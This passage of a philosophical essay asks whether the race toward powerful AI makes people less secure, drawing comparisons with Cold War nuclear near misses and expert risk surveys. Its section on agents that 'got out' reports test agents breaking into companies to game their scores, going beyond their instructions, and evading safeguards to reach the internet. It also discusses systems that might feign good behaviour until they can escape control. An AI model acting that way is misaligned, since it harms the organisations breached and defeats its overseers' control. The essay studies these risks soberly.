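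The philosopher Steven Lee disagreed in *The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence* (1985). He argued that holding hostages is wrong even when they aren't tied up or locked in, because it puts innocent people at risk without their consent to control what someone else does. A gunman who keeps his rifle trained on a sleeping family to make the father obey him has taken hostages, even if the children wake up in the morning and go to school.

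If security is a good, Lee seems to have the stronger argument. Walzer is right that the civilians kept their freedom of movement and bodily integrity. But on any account of objective security that allows for real risks, a policy that puts someone in danger of death reduces her security, and if security is part of her well-being, that is bad for her. Walzer could still say that the threat would be wrong even if it carried no risk, as might be true of a secret bluff.

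Placani's account helps less here. A state that practises deterrence hopes never to carry out its threat, and intends to kill the civilians only if the other side attacks first. It isn't clear whether this conditional intention makes the civilians targets in her sense.

### Near misses

All this assumes that the danger was real. In 2014 the research institute Chatham House published *Too Close for Comfort*, a study of 13 occasions since 1962 on which states came near to using nuclear weapons. The following are among the best-documented close calls and accidents of the nuclear age:

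- **January 1961.** An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.
- **October 1962.** During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to bring a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one account the captain wanted to use it and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close he came.
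- **November 1979.** A training scenario found its way onto the live computers of the North American air defence command and looked like a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers established that there were no missiles.
- **September 1983.** Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for a handful of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, although he could not yet be sure that it was one.
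- **January 1995.** Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile launched from a submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him his nuclear briefcase.

In each of these incidents, something failed and a safeguard worked, and it is hard to know how much weight to give each. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, his superiors might still have dismissed it. Much of the public first learned of Arkhipov's part in 2002, forty years after the crisis. People who had lived through it found out that they had been in more danger than they knew, though the news itself made nobody less secure.

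### How likely was a nuclear war?

There is no long record of nuclear wars from which to calculate a frequency, so researchers have used other methods.

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman estimated the chance of full-scale war by one route at 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. He counted three events in fifty years that might have set off a major crisis, or 6 percent a year, and estimated that a third of such events would lead to a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 percent, and gave the same range for the chance that this use would lead to full-scale war. He then multiplied these figures to get the annual risk.

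Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) modelled a different route, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches its missiles. Their estimates of the annual probability ranged from hundredths of one percent to several percent, depending on assumptions that are hard to check.

Other researchers asked experts. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office, experts on average put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at about 29 percent. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than ten million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among people with outstanding forecasting records.

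| Estimate | Method | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Chain of steps from past crises | Full-scale war | 0.02 to 0.5 percent |
| Barrett and colleagues | Model of false alarms | War between the US and Russia by mistake | Hundredths of one percent to several percent |
| Lugar survey | Expert opinion | Any nuclear attack | About 3.4 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert and forecaster opinion | More than ten million deaths | About 0.05 to 0.24 percent |

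The yearly figures for the two surveys assume the chance is the same every year. The estimates concern different events, so they conflict less than they appear to, but even Hellman's own figures differ by a factor of 25.

The long peace doesn't narrow the range much. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the yearly chance of war has been 0.02 percent since then, the chance of getting to 2026 without one was about 98 percent. At 1 percent a year, it was still 46 percent. Our survival would be really surprising only at something like 5 percent a year, where the chance was about 2 percent.

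### How secure were those decades?

On the pure safety conception, the answer depends almost entirely on these numbers. Suppose a full-scale war would have killed half the population of the countries involved. By Hellman's low estimate, each person's yearly risk of being killed was about 10 in 100,000, slightly less than an American's present risk of dying on the road. By his high estimate, it was 250 in 100,000, about twenty times the risk on the road. People could reasonably call themselves secure at the lower risk, but not at the higher one.

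Herington defines security by objective chance, which gives the same range and also allows security to change from day to day. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If he was roughly right, people had very little security that week and much more a year later. Daemen's stricter definition implies that nobody was fully secure at any time, though in quiet years most people may have come close.

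Waldron's idea of assurance can be divided into confidence and what backs it. Many people were confident enough to plan thirty years ahead. Their confidence was backed by warning systems, safety switches and the good sense of a few officers. These safeguards held, but the near misses suggest that they were much less reliable than people believed. Because the danger threatened whole cities at once, it also put at risk the common life that gave many of those plans their point.

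The closeness and normality accounts give different results for the false alarm of September 1983. A launch may have required only a few men to decide differently, so on the closeness account people were in grave danger regardless of how probable a launch was. On the normality account, the danger depends on how much explanation a launch would have needed. False alarms were fairly normal in complicated systems, but one that got past every check would have called for an explanation.

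If security is robustness, low odds of attack would not have been enough to make people secure. Their survival depended on the restraint of foreign leaders who had the power to kill them, however benevolent those leaders were. In Pettit's terms, though, neither superpower could strike the other with impunity, because each would have been destroyed in return. People in a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear ally had no such protection. By this measure, they may have been less secure than people in Moscow or New York, even though far more missiles were aimed at those cities.

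Whether deterrence harmed the people it threatened overall depends on what would have happened without it. If the fear of nuclear war prevented a conventional third world war, the arsenals may have made most people more secure. Each side's missiles could still have harmed the people they threatened in one respect, as a surgeon harms a patient by cutting her open to save her life. But by the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, and one more aimed at Moscow hardly reduced a Muscovite's security any further.

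## Is a world racing toward powerful AI already less secure?

Several companies are competing to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, or *superintelligence*, which would far surpass them. Nobody knows how dangerous such a system would be, whereas people under nuclear deterrence knew what a warhead would do. Some researchers fear that it could escape human control or help someone kill millions of people. Neither has happened, but security concerns the future, so people could already have lost some of it, much as a worker's job becomes less secure on the day her employer secretly decides to close the factory next year.

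### Less secure than what?

Whether the race makes people less secure depends on what we compare it with and which goods we mean. Suppose a woman has a 10 percent chance of dying of disease in the next ten years. More powerful AI would lower that chance by speeding up medical research, but it might also kill everyone.

| | No further AI | Slower, coordinated development | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
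| Chance that disease kills her | 10 percent | 9 percent | 8 percent |
| Chance that AI kills everyone | 0 | 0.4 percent | 1 percent |
| Her chance of dying from either | 10 percent | 9.4 percent | 8.9 percent |

On these figures, her own life is more secure under the race than under either alternative, but humanity's survival is less secure. So are her children's future, her town and anything else she hopes will outlast her, since they depend on humanity surviving.

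The real figures are unknown and might favour either side. But the example shows why a claim about the race has to subtract the dangers AI may reduce from those it adds, and why a net gain in one good doesn't show whether the others also gain. The most useful comparison is probably with slower, coordinated development, since few people who want to slow the race propose giving up AI altogether.

### Existential security

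The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term *existential security* for a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". In his book *The Precipice*, he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or a permanent dystopia.

The second half of the definition matters because small risks accumulate. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that even a very low yearly risk, if it never falls, practically guarantees an eventual catastrophe. At a constant risk of 10 percent a century, humanity has about a 35 percent chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 0.5 percent chance of surviving fifty. If the risk starts at 10 percent and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81 percent. Existential security therefore requires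 a risk that either keeps falling or is extremely low and roughly stable.

This condition is much more demanding than the security of one person's life. Someone with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe over the next fifty years has little to fear from one, but humanity would face serious trouble if the risk continued at the same rate for 100,000 years.

It also follows that the AI race can't have destroyed humanity's existential security if humanity never had any, and it probably didn't, because the world has thousands of nuclear weapons. The race could still have made existential security harder to reach, or easier if AI turns out to help people control other dangers.

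Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question whether this condition is attainable and whether it is as clearly good as people who study existential risk tend to assume. Their doubts relate to the earlier worry about securitization, since a government that promised to keep humanity safe forever could justify almost any power.

### The security dilemma

The *security dilemma* is a standard explanation in international relations of how a race can endanger everyone in it. When one state tries to protect itself, it makes other states less safe. Those states arm in response, and the first state may end up less safe than before. Robert Jervis argued in the 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones.

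AI seems to fit the second condition very well. A system that can find flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count planes or missiles. Two states may therefore disagree about which is ahead, and each may enter a confrontation expecting to win.

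Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state which hurries to dominate AI endangers other states whether it fails or succeeds. If it loses control of its system, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to overpower its rivals. The three writers expect rivals to deter such projects by threatening sabotage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that an American superintelligence project would give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

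Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would start a war over the other's research, since both have nuclear weapons and politicians tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think the danger would grow if one side's systems were visibly improving themselves, or if the race worsened the dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They also say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American policy that assumes a race could help to create one.

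Companies face a version of the same problem. In a 2026 letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing the whole industry.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the prospect of a shared disaster doesn't make developers more careful. Suppose each of two developers believes that the other will soon launch a powerful system. The first to launch gains 100 and the second gains 10, but the launch carries a risk of disaster that would fall equally on both, with an expected loss of 50 each. Launching first is then worth 50, and launching second is worth −40. If the disaster is ten times as bad, the figures are −400 and −490.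 Going first is better by 90 in both cases, because a developer's expected loss from the disaster is the same whether it launches first or second.

With the worse disaster, both developers would do far better if neither launched. In the model, they still race because each assumes the other will launch and expects the same danger whoever goes first. A treaty that each could verify would remove the first assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) defends the more hopeful view that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

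The security dilemma explains how people who all want to be safe could make one another less safe. It doesn't show how large the danger is, or whether the people exposed to it have lost anything if the danger passes without causing harm.

### Harm, consent and domination

Philosophers who write about AI have mostly discussed the danger in terms other than security. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines definitions of the field that refer to the harms AI might cause, and rejects a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and lesser ones. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues from risk and consent. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers, while AI companies have asked almost none of the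 eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) come closest to the idea of robust security. They distinguish between those who decide about a risk, those who benefit from it and those exposed to it, and use republican theory to ask when the deciders dominate the others.

None of these writers bases the case on the claim that people have lost objective security as a good in its own right, and all of them could be right even if security were valuable only because it is useful. Waldron, Herington and Pettit did not develop their accounts with an AI race in mind. Applying those accounts to the race is therefore an extrapolation, and none of the three philosophers is committed to the results.

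### What experts think the chances are

On Herington's definition, people are less secure if the race has lowered the objective chance that they will keep their lives, homes and other goods. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so researchers ask experts to estimate it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the five years to late 2030. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy.

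The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic results if organizations and governments went on as they were. The average estimate was 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or cyberattack, and 16.6 percent for competition among developers and states. The experts put only five risks above 10 percent if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions, but they still put all 24 above 5 percent.

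These figures support the claim that people are less secure than they could be. The experts judged that affordable measures would move 13 kinds of catastrophe below the 10 percent mark. But we can't add the 24 figures together, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

The figures are also a poor measure of how secure any one person's life is. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,200. If every catastrophe from dangerous capabilities killed exactly that many, a 21.5 percent chance of one in five years would give each person a risk of death of about 0.5 in 100,000 a year, far less than an American's risk of dying on the road. A catastrophe that caused a $100 billion loss might kill nobody. But some catastrophes could kill many more than a million people, and the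 survey's scale puts them all in one class.

Extinction is different because it would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the risk that it happens. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in an earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that is about 39 in 100,000 a year, or three times the risk of dying on the road. Häggström thinks the risk of AI wiping out humanity is well above 10 percent.

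Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that several independent dangers could each lead to catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. If there were five such dangers, each with a 5 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 23 percent. Repeated risks add up in the same way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction for AI's benefits. Häggström points out that if every new model carried that risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (the exact number is 35).

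Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are opinions, not frequencies, and warn that a small change in the definitions could move a risk across the 10 percent line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide disagreement among experts about whether people could lose control of AI. Both the survey and that report came before the incidents of the following summer.

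If the experts are even roughly right, the race leaves people less secure against catastrophe than they would be in a more careful world. Someone who believes in objective chance should be much less confident of that than Bao's doctor could be about her heart, because nobody has a record of other civilizations that built superintelligence.

### Agents that got out

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill at cyberattacks broke into real companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An *agent* is an AI system that can take actions such as running programs and visiting websites. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to score higher on the test. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently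 to learn how the scoring worked.

Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes further incidents in which OpenAI agents went beyond their instructions. In one, agents found keys to access Department of Education data, although they collected only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In September, a model that OpenAI was training got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet.

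The agents harmed the companies they broke into. For everyone else, the incidents resemble the near misses of the Cold War and raise the question of how close the world came to something worse.

The answer depends on which bad outcome we mean. On the closeness account, there was a high risk that the agents would steal private data or knock out an important service by accident, since they were already inside systems they had no permission to enter. A catastrophe that killed millions seems much more remote. It would have required far more capable agents and either a goal that led them to cause such damage or a person directing them to do it.

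Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* discusses a case in which a drug company's AI system uses deceit and coercion that nobody intended, and calls it a near miss for a much larger catastrophe. A system more aware of its situation might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. This suggests that a limited accident can be close to a catastrophe in that the system already tends to act against its users' wishes, even if it is still far from being able to get away with it. The agents of July had that tendency to some degree. Because AI systems have been improving quickly, they may be getting closer to being able to get away with acting on it.

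The answer is slightly different on the normality account. After several such incidents in one year, another unauthorized break-in would hardly need a special explanation, but a world-ending attack still would.

Incidents are easy to overrate as evidence. Suppose that before July someone thought there was a 10 percent chance that developers will be unable to contain much more capable agents. Suppose she also thought that incidents like these had a 90 percent chance of happening in 2026 if this hypothesis was true, and a 30 percent chance if it was false, since new technology always has early problems. After seeing the incidents, she should raise her estimate from 10 to 25 percent (0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27)). That is a large increase, but she should still think the hypothesis is probably false.

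The incidents themselves also did not make the long-term danger much greater. Like the survey that found an old mine under a town, they mostly revealed a problem that was already there, and they gave companies a reason to fix it. Companies can't learn from a failure that nobody notices. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), racing makes it harder to notice signs of danger, to be cautious, and to do research on *alignment*, the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend.

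On the closeness account, therefore, people with data on ordinary computer networks were less secure in the summer of 2026 than they knew. The account supports only a weak claim about the largest harms, because whether humanity was close to catastrophe depends on judgments about future systems that no incident so far can settle.

### If one developer behaves worse

The obvious case to consider when assessing robust security is one in which most developers behave as they do now but one behaves worse. This is plausible in a race, because a developer who falls behind has a reason to cut corners.

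Suppose there are six leading developers, a dangerous system from any one of them could cause a catastrophe, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being careful enough. The chance that all six are careful enough is only about 74 percent. If we raise each developer's chance to 99.9 percent, people would be very likely to survive, but the more basic difficulty is that their survival would still depend on all six developers choosing to behave well.

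Pettit wants more than good odds because our safety depends on other people's free choices. That reason applied poorly to Bao's heart, but it applies well to the race toward powerful AI, because people decide whether to build and release AI systems, whatever we think about the choices of the systems themselves.

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have sorted the ways humanity might survive powerful AI into four *survival stories*. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply to them, explains that their method starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asks what could save it, whereas most people assume that humanity will go on and look for what could destroy it. We can test how robust each story is by asking whether humanity would still survive if we added one careless developer.

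| What saves humanity | Would it still work with one careless developer? |
|---|---|
| Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough | Yes |
| People ban the research | Only if they can catch and stop violators |
| Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Not if the careless developer's system has other goals |
| People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Only if they can do this to every developer's systems |

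The first story is robust, but nobody can make it true. The others depend on rules or abilities that reach every developer, including the worst.

Little of this was in place in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

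Companies nonetheless held back several times. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack and again in September. It resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* (in Russian). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. The most recent step, described in Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January to improve its safety and security. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using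 it in research to make later models more capable.

In Pettit's terms, these decisions gave the public a thin good, restraint. It is less clear that they gave anyone the rich good of being able to count on it. In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It still paused in November, but it might have decided differently if a rival had been about to overtake it. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as new problems emerge, which is reassuring about its intentions but leaves the decision with the company.

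*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In a closer race, a careful company gives up more by stopping, and a less careful one can take its place sooner.

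Amodei seems to accept the conclusion. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wrote that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law". He wants American law to require risk assessments before training and before release, independent tests, and a regulator that can ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

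The European Union already has binding rules in its AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, require them to reduce serious risks and fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. Developers can't break these rules with complete impunity, which on Pettit's theory makes a difference even if the Commission never imposes a fine. But the Act mainly applies to companies that put models on the European market. It would do less to stop a laboratory that kept its most powerful model for its own use, or a state that built one in secret.

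The race does leave people insecure on the robustness analysis, and this is the clearest result of any of the analyses. It depends on two claims rather than a survey of experts. The first is that one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, and the second is that nothing yet reliably prevents a developer from being careless. A sceptic can deny the first. The robustness analysis also can't measure how much worse off people are than they would be with fewer or slower developers who were equally unaccountable.

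Waldron's idea of assurance leads to a similar result. People who take out thirty-year mortgages or train for long careers rely on the world staying much the same, and whether it does now depends partly on the judgment of a few executives. That judgment provides some assurance, since those executives did stop several times in 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks it is still badly inadequate. He accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but doubts that the same kind of care and competence will be enough for superintelligence.

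### A danger nobody can leave

Nobody can avoid the danger of a superintelligent system by declining to use it, in the way that a person who fears flying can stay on the ground. If AI caused human extinction, a farmer who had never owned a telephone would die with everyone else. Security from this danger perhaps fits the economist's definition of a public good better than any other kind of security does.

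A company that stops training AI for six weeks bears the whole loss of time and sales itself. If the pause makes the world safer, eight billion people benefit, including its competitors' customers and staff. As with other public goods, this is a reason for governments to intervene.

Waldron's warning against treating all security this way still applies. Extinction would kill everyone, but smaller disasters would harm some people more than others. An attack on hospital computers would hurt the sick more than the healthy, and a rich country could repair its power grid sooner than a poor one. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks of AI, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments and regulators. People who control a danger have less reason to reduce it if they would suffer less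 from it.

The benefits are uneven too. A shareholder may accept some risk in exchange for great wealth, while someone in a poor country runs the same risk of extinction and may wait years for a new medicine. Describing the race as a trade-off that "we" make between safety and progress would hide this unevenness, as talk of balancing liberty against security often does.

Consent can't easily solve the problem. If every person had to agree, anyone could veto a project that affected everybody, and Häggström accepts that this rule would have made much useful technology impossible. He proposes collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. But the citizens of the few countries where companies build these systems would still be deciding for everyone else.

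*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) instead appeals to rights, basing a duty of states to regulate AI on the right to life. On Shue's account, people can demand protection only against standard threats, meaning dangers that are common, serious and within society's power to reduce. Superintelligence would be a serious threat, and society might be able to control it, but it would not be a common one. It seems odd to exclude a danger only because it would be the first of its kind and might kill everyone before it could become common. Cyberattacks by AI agents fit Shue's account more easily because they have already happened several times.

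### Perhaps nothing is wrong

There is also a good case that the race has not made the world less secure. Powerful AI may be a long way off. In a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who doubt that AI will soon transform the economy, because even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement, production and ordinary use. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

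If the sceptics are right, people's security over the next ten years is largely intact, at least against the greatest dangers. Slow progress doesn't remove the whole problem, because a twenty-year-old still has an interest in what happens in 2060. But it does leave more time for laws and safety research, and the chance of solving the problem depends partly on how much time people have.

AI may also make people safer. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose the race, list several ways AI could promote peace. Growth could reduce conflict over scarce resources, monitoring could make arms treaties easier to verify, and calmer analysis could correct the misjudgments that lead to war. Better medicine would make individual lives more secure, as in the invented table. A system that noticed the laboratory's mistake with Bao's scan would have helped her if doctors could have treated the defect. These benefits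 count against the claim that AI reduces security, but less against the claim that *racing* does, since people might get most of them only a little later if development were slower.

The methods developers already have, or will have in time, may be good enough. Amodei believes that the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small". He may be right even though nobody can yet prove it.

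The Manhattan Project faced a similar risk. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, its physicists considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They judged it very unlikely, but a report published the next year still recommended further work on the question. We now know it couldn't have happened. Häggström uses the story to show that those in charge gambled, given what they knew at the time.

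On an objective account, however, they made no one less secure in that respect, because the laws of physics ruled the disaster out and its chance was always zero. The physicists who worried were like Dina, who feared that her heart would kill her although it was healthy. If some fact about how AI systems learn already ensures that present methods will keep them harmless, the whole world may now be in Dina's position. In that case, the surveys would measure only the experts' ignorance.

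The comparison is imperfect because the safety of future AI depends on later decisions, while the atmosphere's behaviour didn't. Developers have yet to design many of the systems or choose how to train them, so there may be no hidden fact that already settles the outcome. Even a method that works protects only against the systems whose developers use it, and it wouldn't stop a person from using an obedient system to attack others.

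Discovering that present methods suffice would greatly weaken the claim that the race has lowered people's chances of survival. It would do less to answer the complaint about robustness unless every developer also had to use those methods. If present methods do suffice but nobody has discovered this yet, people have only one part of assurance, the protection itself, without good grounds to rely on it.
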